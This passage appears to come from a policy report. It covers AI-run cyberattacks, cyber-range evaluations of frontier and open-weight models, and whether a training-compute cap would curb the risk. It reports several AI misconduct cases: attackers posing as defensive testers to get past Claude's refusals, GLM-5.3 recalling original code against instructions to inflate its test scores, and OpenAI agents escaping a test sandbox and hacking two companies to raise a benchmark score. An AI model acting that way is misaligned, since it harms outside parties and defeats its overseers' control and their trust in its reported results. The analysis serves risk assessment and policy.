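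AISI's results are consistent with this. For an April 2026 report, it tested several models on The Last Ones, including Sonnet 4.5. The second-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, so Sonnet 4.5 completed at most 16 on average.

Anthropic wrote in its system card that the five failures pointed to a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run a whole cyber operation mostly on its own. People who tested the model by hand also thought it could not run such operations. Anthropic published the card about two weeks after it detected a campaign in which, by its later account, an older Claude model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

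The difference in conditions explains much of the contradiction. Carnegie Mellon University researchers had designed both the ranges and Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's high-level requests into the necessary commands. Anthropic left Incalmo out of the Sonnet 4.5 tests because the models had improved, but it had made a large difference to older models. In Anthropic's example, Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in 2024, never reached the data collection stage with only a command line, but completed it with the toolkit. GTG-1002's framework gave Claude similar help, and the operators could discard false results and restart failed runs.

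The attackers also needed much less consistency than testers look for. A system that fails on five of nine test networks, and often fails on the other four, could easily get into a handful of 30 organisations.

The tests make Anthropic's account of the campaign plausible, but they can't confirm the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because no published test ran a 2025 model in a framework like the attackers' with a human operator. Test results can also mislead. Someone who read only the system card's conclusion would have thought such a campaign unlikely, although Anthropic warned in the same document that better scaffolding, larger budgets and repeated attempts might already unlock much more than its tests had measured.

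Anthropic's tests of refusals had a similar gap. With the protections used in Claude Code, Sonnet 4 refused about 99 per cent of openly malicious requests and 95 per cent of innocent-sounding requests that involved malicious files. It did not refuse about one disguised request in twenty, and an attacker can ask again. A separate test counted helping with legitimate defensive work, such as discovering vulnerabilities, as a success, and Sonnet 4 helped in 79 per cent of those cases. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be doing defensive testing, so they were posing as the users Anthropic wanted the model to help.

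### The rise in ability during 2026

Models improved steadily at hacking before 2026 and then much faster. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. The leading public models could now get more than halfway through a simulated attack on a company, completing nearly six times as many steps as their predecessors of a year and a half earlier, which had barely got started. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model had finished the attack.

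Weeks later, in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish. The model also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level single challenges. Before April 2025, no model had solved any challenge at that level. The table below gives the published results on the range.

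| Model | Results published | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

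Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten and 26 to 88 per cent for six in ten, so the two Mythos results alone don't prove that the later version was better. Firmer evidence comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on it, and the later one completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI pointed out that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new model.

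Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview but not the later one. Parity with GPT-5.5 would make Mythos less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but no less capable. If anything, two companies reaching the same level within weeks makes the ability harder to contain.

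### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a route to taking control of it. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The new range simulates a company doing sensitive research, and its designers planted no way in. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on its machines.

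AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. The true success rate behind 12 out of 12 could be as low as 74 per cent, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck.

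The models started on a single Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but they had no passwords for the network. AISI told them only to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, and it goes clearly beyond the known methods of GTG-1002.

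GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. At $168 each, attempts on 30 such networks would cost around $5,000, a trivial sum for a state or an established criminal group.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not have got the same results from the public versions. No person or AI responded to alerts. AISI also turned off Windows protections that isolate passwords from the rest of the system, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into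 the outward-facing servers.

The router mistake is probably the most important of these, because it means the test mostly measures what the models can do after they have a foothold, and reveals little about how well they break in from outside. Attackers often get a foothold by other means, though, and real companies misconfigure routers too. The network was also unusually small and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users. Some of these features probably helped the models and others hindered them, since attackers usually exploit old equipment and careless users.

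AISI thinks the models might do better still with improved scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering them. But it didn't test how much they would add to a human attacker's own abilities, so uplift remains an open question even here. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to resist the models for much longer. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

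### What changes when someone defends the network

AI's stealth, which matters more to spies than to extortionists, has improved much less than its ability to break in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. The average success rate rose from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 per cent on evasion. In March, the NCSC had also found that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

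Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of active defence. They ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI agents that tightened security settings, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. The attacker captured between 41 and 100 per cent of its targets without defenders, depending on the scenario, and between 0 and 55 per cent with them. On one network of 30 machines, its success fell from 100 per cent to zero under the best defensive strategy. On a military-style network, the number of machines it captured fell from all 16 to none.

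These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the defenders. In one strategy, a single agent had full control of every machine on the network. Few companies would give an AI that much power over systems their staff need to use. In some tests the attacker had only an hour, whereas real attackers can wait. In one scenario, a smaller defending model locked itself out, did not replace stolen passwords and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents of this kind.

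Outside the laboratory, defenders may not get the chance to respond this way. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In summer 2026, models from four developers reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Many real networks are evidently easier to break into than Zero Energy. By September, however, nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks that matched the models' improvement.

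### Open-weight models and their lag

Testing a closed model with its safeguards switched off overstates the danger of the version its developer sells. For an open-weight model, the same test is close to real conditions, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards.

In July 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It did much worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, it scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the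 most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). It moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the standard is lenient because a scenario counts as completed even if the model succeeds in only one of many attempts.

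Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied heavily on memory in a different test, which asked it to find flaws the company had planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it to spot what had changed. It did this even when told not to. Recalling code this way would not help to find an unknown flaw in a real program, because there is no correct version to remember. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so scores on this type of test may be too high for both GLM-5.3 and closed models.

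The results allow a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones:

- Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so.
- Its average of 17 steps was slightly above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.
- GLM-5.3 showed multi-stage abilities that Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about ten months before the GLM test.

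The lag is therefore between three and ten months for attacks on weakly defended networks. It is probably longer for writing difficult exploits. It is probably also longer for reliable attacks, since the best closed models completed The Last Ones six or seven times as often as Kimi K3. The estimate rests on very few models, and the testers may not have given all of them the same budget. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so if the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model with its ability would appear between December 2026 and July 2027.

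The lag has already ended for the abilities used in the GTG-1002 campaign. Kimi K3's average on The Last Ones was higher than Sonnet 4.5's, and Sonnet 4.5 was better than the models available to the group. Since July 2026, a spy service with enough hardware has been able to run a model at least as good at this kind of work as the ones the group had, on its own machines, where no developer can monitor it.

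### How developers define dangerous hacking ability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, has the most explicit scale, with two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical, as OpenAI explained in August 2026, if it can do either of the following without human help: find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

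OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so all its 2025 models fell below that level. GPT-5.6 Sol was still High. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra was Critical, and in November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

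Irregular's findings fit the rating less well. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, although some standard protections were turned off. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on this, and the testers have no common standard for it.

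OpenAI released the Astra models with stronger safeguards instead of withholding them. It reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still let through about one attempt in twelve, not counting any that account monitoring might catch.

In 2025 Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. According to the Sonnet 4.5 system card, the company watched for three developments: unsophisticated groups carrying out more high-impact attacks, a dramatic increase in smaller attacks such as ransomware against small companies, and significant help to the most advanced attackers, including states. Anthropic judged that no current model could substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic attacks. The GTG-1002 campaign shows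 that a model can be useful to a state's hackers while its developer rates the danger as low. It does not contradict Anthropic's judgement, because stealing data from a few organisations is serious but not catastrophic.

The same is true of OpenAI's scale. GTG-1002 was operating about five months before OpenAI rated any of its own models High. OpenAI did not rate Claude, and the two companies' models may have differed, but the tests give no evidence that the Claude models of September 2025 could automate whole operations against well-protected targets. The group didn't need them to, because it used a framework to run them and people made a few of the decisions.

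By June 2026, Anthropic was matching its safeguards to each model's hacking ability. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 protections similar to those of two somewhat more capable models, and described all three as much worse at hacking than Mythos 5. Anthropic had not optimised Sonnet 5 for hacking and thought any skill it showed probably came from its general abilities. If so, a developer can't keep a model below a dangerous level just by leaving hacking out of its training.

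## How much training the models involved had needed

Whether a compute cap would have prevented the GTG-1002 campaign depends on how much training went into the model the group used. Anthropic has never disclosed how much compute it used to train that model. MIRI would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, and the best available estimates put the model at 50 to 150 times that limit. An open-weight model that attackers used in June 2026 took only about ten times the limit.

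### Estimates for the Claude models

Claude Code offered several models in September 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025 and Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Sonnet 4.5 came out too late, so the attackers probably used Sonnet 4, one of the Opus models, or a mixture, with a cheaper model for the easy tasks. This is an inference from the release dates, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

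Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet 4 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Opus 4 about 1.5 × 10^26, with a range for Opus 4 of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It marks both figures as speculative. It starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4. Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model, and Opus 4 is larger and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Neither estimate uses a parameter or token count.

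The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is slightly better. Anthropic's comments suggest that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimates that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The figure for Sonnet 4 is at least plausible, since it falls in the middle of that range.

At face value, the estimate puts Sonnet 4's training compute at half of 10^26, which is 50 times what MIRI's ban would allow. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute it knew. An error of that size would leave Sonnet 4 far above the ban's limit of 10^24 but could put it over 10^26.

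### Estimates for open-weight models

Open-weight models are easier to place, because their developers often publish the parameter and token counts. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters that a token passes through cost computation, so the formula for pretraining becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

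The attacks that Hunt.io traced to servers in Hong Kong used DeepSeek-v4-pro for reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the model, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of only the active ones would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 33 times too high and more than the estimate for Opus 4. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

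Estimating the training compute of GLM-5.3, which completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, starts with an earlier version, GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on that version, gives 40 billion active parameters, and Business Wire reports 28.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, so GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. SemiAnalysis describes GLM-5.3 as a release that changed only the post-training, so its total is at least GLM-5's figure, plus whatever its developer, Zhipu AI, added between the two versions.

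The formula leaves out post-training, which matters most for V4-Pro because its pretraining compute was 3 per cent below 10^25. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one model to imitate them all. If post-training took more than about 3 per cent of the pretraining compute, V4-Pro's total compute passed 10^25.

Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are open-weight models from 2025. The table shows which models a developer could have trained under four possible caps. It includes GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 for comparison, using Epoch AI's estimates.

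| Model | Estimated FLOP | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10^24 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GLM-5.3 | at least 6.8 × 10^24 | no | probably | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at least 9.7 × 10^24 | no | borderline | yes | yes |
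| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10^25 | no | no | probably | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | no | no | probably | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | no | no | probably not | yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | no | no | no | yes |

MIRI's cap would have ruled out every model in the table, including GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The campaign is therefore no evidence that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could have done the same work in 2025. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, shows how capable a model trained with about that much compute was at the time. It scores 125.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That is about the same as the original GPT-4 (125.8) and far below Sonnet 4 (142.3).

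A cap of 10^25 would have blocked the Claude models but not all models of similar general ability. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 came out six days after Sonnet 4 and scores 141.7, well within the margin of error of Sonnet 4's score, although R1 took about a twelfth of the compute. Perhaps Epoch AI's compute figure for Sonnet 4 is too high, or the index doesn't measure abilities that the extra training produced, such as reliability over long tasks. DeepSeek may also have trained more efficiently. In any case, Sonnet 4's compute is the amount one company used, and another might have reached the same ability with much less.

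A cap of 10^26 FLOP would mainly restrict the largest new models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level and projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. If the estimate of Sonnet 4's compute is right, the cap would still allow anyone to train a model with that much compute.

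### New training and models that already exist

The table shows which models developers could train from scratch, not which ones people could use, because MIRI's agreement would leave existing models in service. If a cap of 10^24 took effect tomorrow, no company could legally train another DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but anyone who had downloaded the present one would still have it. Its developer could not recall those copies, whereas the developer of a closed model such as Sonnet 4 can withdraw it from its own servers.

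The limit on unmonitored chips wouldn't necessarily prevent this either. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters in four bits (half a byte) each, so the model takes up a little over 800 gigabytes. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so V4-Pro should fit with room for its working data. V4-Flash needs only about 150 gigabytes, which two or three of the chips could hold.

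A cap could therefore stop all new training above the limit and still have almost no effect on attackers who were content with the models of 2026. It would keep them from getting better models unless someone found a way to train one within the limit.

### How fast the gap closes

Algorithmic progress is the main way that could happen. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a gap of factor G closes after

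t = ln G ÷ ln r years.

For Sonnet 4 and MIRI's cap, G is 50. If the compute needed to train an equally able model falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the gap closes about 3.6 years after Sonnet 4's release, and a developer could train such a model with 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2028. If it falls tenfold a year, the gap closes in 1.7 years, by early 2027. The next table adds other rates and the fourfold gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the cap.

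| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fiftyfold gap (Sonnet 4) | Fourfold gap (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 50-fold | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, so errors in Sonnet 4's estimated compute matter less than errors in the rate. If Sonnet 4 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, the wait would be seven or eight months longer at the threefold rate and less than four months longer at the tenfold rate.

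The rate at which the compute requirement falls is very uncertain. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how long the requirement takes to halve. Its confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months is equivalent to a fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists later studies with central estimates of 3-, 6- and 16-fold. The highest is by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's agreement, so the agreement's own rate is at the low end. The article's own guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though it says this guess might change from day to day.

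Most of these studies compare models that companies have already released. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a model took to train, and few benchmarks stay useful for long enough to show a trend. Comparing two models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Comparing R1 with Sonnet 4 has the same problem, because two models released in the same week can't be used to measure how quickly methods improve.

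DeepSeek-V4 allows a more sensible check because it came out about a year after Sonnet 4. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro did better than Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger than Sonnet 4. This suggests that an ability that took Anthropic about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train took DeepSeek at most about 10^25 a year later. That fivefold fall lies between the threefold and tenfold rates. It also means that the training compute needed had fallen from 50 times MIRI's cap to about 10 times by June 2026. However, DeepSeek was testing its own product, and the tests did not measure hacking.

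### What OpenAI's loss figures add

OpenAI published its pretraining loss in November 2026, giving outsiders a rare look at a leading developer's internal data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

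Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, and a cap would stop the part of the fall that came from more compute. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the gap to the cap now closes seven times faster. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much compute went into each model on OpenAI's chart.

At least some of the jump has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made its training runs larger. On this account, the line is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and the earlier flat line made progress in the field look slower than it was. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artefact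 of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This flat period may matter more for hacking, because during it AI models went from answering questions about hacking to carrying out much of an intrusion. If Anthropic's models developed similarly, most of the gain came from post-training and from letting models reason for longer.

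### What research restrictions would change

MIRI's agreement would also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. Under the formula, if the restrictions halved the pace of progress (on a logarithmic scale), the time to close a gap would double, so the fiftyfold gap would take 7.1 years to close instead of 3.6, or 3.4 instead of 1.7. If they stopped progress altogether, the gap would close only as far as existing methods allowed. Some of those methods may not be public, since companies keep much of their research secret.

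A restriction on algorithms alone would miss a large part of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applied to large models, and a ban stopped all work on algorithms but none on data, the fiftyfold gap would close in about 5.4 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the tenfold rate.

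Those experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap, so the share could be quite different for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little for a small training run, or even make it worse, but help more as compute grows. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the experimenters, reports the same pattern for innovations from 2012 to 2023.

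This pattern strengthens the case for a cap, because if past efficiency gains depended partly on ever-larger training runs, a rule that stops the runs from growing would also slow the gains. The experimenters' figures imply a yearly improvement of only 2.23-fold at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the fiftyfold gap would take almost five years to close. But they extrapolated that rate from experiments at or below 10^18 FLOP, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training. Developers working at 10^24 FLOP could also use any method that larger runs had already shown to work at that size.

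### What a count of training compute leaves out

Post-training counts towards a compute cap, but it can add a lot of ability per operation. GLM-5.3 gained enough ability from post-training that Zhipu delayed releasing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. MIRI's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is about 1.5 per cent of GLM-5's pretraining compute. It is unclear whether GLM-5.3's post-training stayed within that limit. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

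Scaffolding adds nothing to the training compute count, and GTG-1002's framework would work just as well with a model trained under a cap. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study that found individual improvements after pretraining often helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. An improvement of that size would shrink a fiftyfold gap to between tenfold and less than twofold. However, Claude already had good scaffolding in the 2025 campaign, so a model below the cap would need a better framework than GTG-1002's to gain this much on Claude.

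A user can also make up for less training by using more computation when the model runs. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which took only about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute, performs about as well on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to think for longer. It still does worse on the most complex agent tasks, which are probably closer to a long intrusion. V4-Flash uses about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per token, so 100 million tokens take 2.6 × 10^18, or about a millionth of its training compute. One H100 at half its peak speed could do that in an hour and a half, though generating text usually runs less efficiently. AISI found that attack performance kept rising as it allowed models more computation, so a user can get more out of a small model with relatively little computation.

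Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute. At the same ratio, a student of Sonnet 4 would need 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only just above MIRI's cap. The ratio may not carry over, since the teacher, BERT, was a small language model from 2018 that could not act as an agent. But distillation is now a normal part of training, and DeepSeek used it to combine its specialist models into V4.

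Estimates of training compute usually leave out the teacher's, so they understate the compute behind a distilled model. They can also exaggerate algorithmic progress if a new model needed less compute only because it learned from an older one. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't by itself take a student beyond what its teacher can do. That limit is useful for a cap meant to prevent superintelligence, but it is less reassuring for hacking, because the teachers that would remain in use can already run much of an intrusion.

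An agreement could count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, which would put any student of Sonnet 4 far over the limit. Inspectors would then have to find out where the training text came from, and ordinary web text now includes a lot of AI-written material.

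## What the episodes imply for a limit on AI capability

People who reacted publicly to the GTG-1002 campaign argued over whether to regulate AI companies and whom the rules would favour, but few mentioned training compute. Whether the campaign and the later cases support a cap depends on which harm the cap is meant to prevent.

### The political reaction

On 13 November 2025, the day Anthropic announced the campaign, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on social media that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority "tomorrow". Common Dreams printed his post along with a calmer one by Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Wiener said that California had managed to pass safety legislation for large AI developers, but that the industry, except for Anthropic, was still pushing for a federal ban on state rules.

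Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who then worked at Meta, objected to Murphy's reaction. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open-source competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting rules written to suit itself.

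Neither Murphy nor LeCun engaged much with the evidence. Murphy went from about 30 attempted break-ins to the destruction of "us" without explaining how one would lead to the other. LeCun's charge is about motive, and the November report gives it little support. In that report, Anthropic asked for more use of AI in defence, better safeguards and more sharing of threat information, and did not mention open-weight models. Later events fit the charge better. By July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) was describing a dispute in which OpenAI and Anthropic wanted closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which would benefit them commercially.

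Congress responded with letters and a hearing. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 26 November, asking him to testify. The three Republican chairmen who signed the letter said the campaign showed what a well-resourced state group could do with commercial American AI, "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", but added that the same abilities were critical for defence.

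Anthropic sent Logan Graham to the hearing on 17 December. Representative Andy Ogles opened by saying that the hearing was "not about slowing innovation". Representative Morgan Luttrell doubted that the United States could stop, because everyone else would keep going. His objection applies to a country that stops alone, and MIRI accepts the point. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, which is one reason they want China in the agreement.

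When Representative Seth Magaziner asked what regulation would guarantee adequate guardrails, Royal Hansen of Google pointed to security guidelines his company had published. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, were more concerned about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham also wanted to keep such chips out of China. According to the record of the House Committee on Homeland Security, he asked as well for government testing of models, faster sharing of threat information and better tools for defenders. Chip controls in effect limit one country's compute, whereas MIRI's cap would also apply to the United States.

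By August 2026 some senators wanted firmer rules. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), five Democrats criticised the administration for judging new models case by case, without clear standards. The White House's process for reviewing models before release was then voluntary.

### The harm a cap cannot prevent

The most direct argument against a cap is that it comes too late to prevent AI-run espionage. Models that can run most of an intrusion already exist, a cap on training does not affect finished models, and attackers who have them will keep using them. This is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the argument in full.

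The evidence supports the first premise for attackers who supply scaffolding and a person to approve a few steps. The second premise is true of MIRI's draft by design. The third premise holds for open-weight models, but not for closed models that a developer can withdraw. A government could order websites to stop hosting the model files and companies to stop running them, but a spy service with its own copy would ignore the order. The argument therefore succeeds for attacks at the level of GTG-1002.

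A cap could still be useful, because MIRI wants one mainly for another reason. Scher and colleagues write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and Scher and colleagues fear that a misaligned superintelligence would leave humanity powerless or extinct. They treat protection against misuse as a further benefit, which might win the support of people who don't share that fear. Their main case doesn't depend on the GTG-1002 campaign. But anyone who supports a halt mainly to stop AI-assisted hacking would get less from it than they might expect.

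An accident at OpenAI, in which no attacker directed the AI agents, is more relevant to MIRI's main concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling these models "rogue". They argue that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and that the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system.

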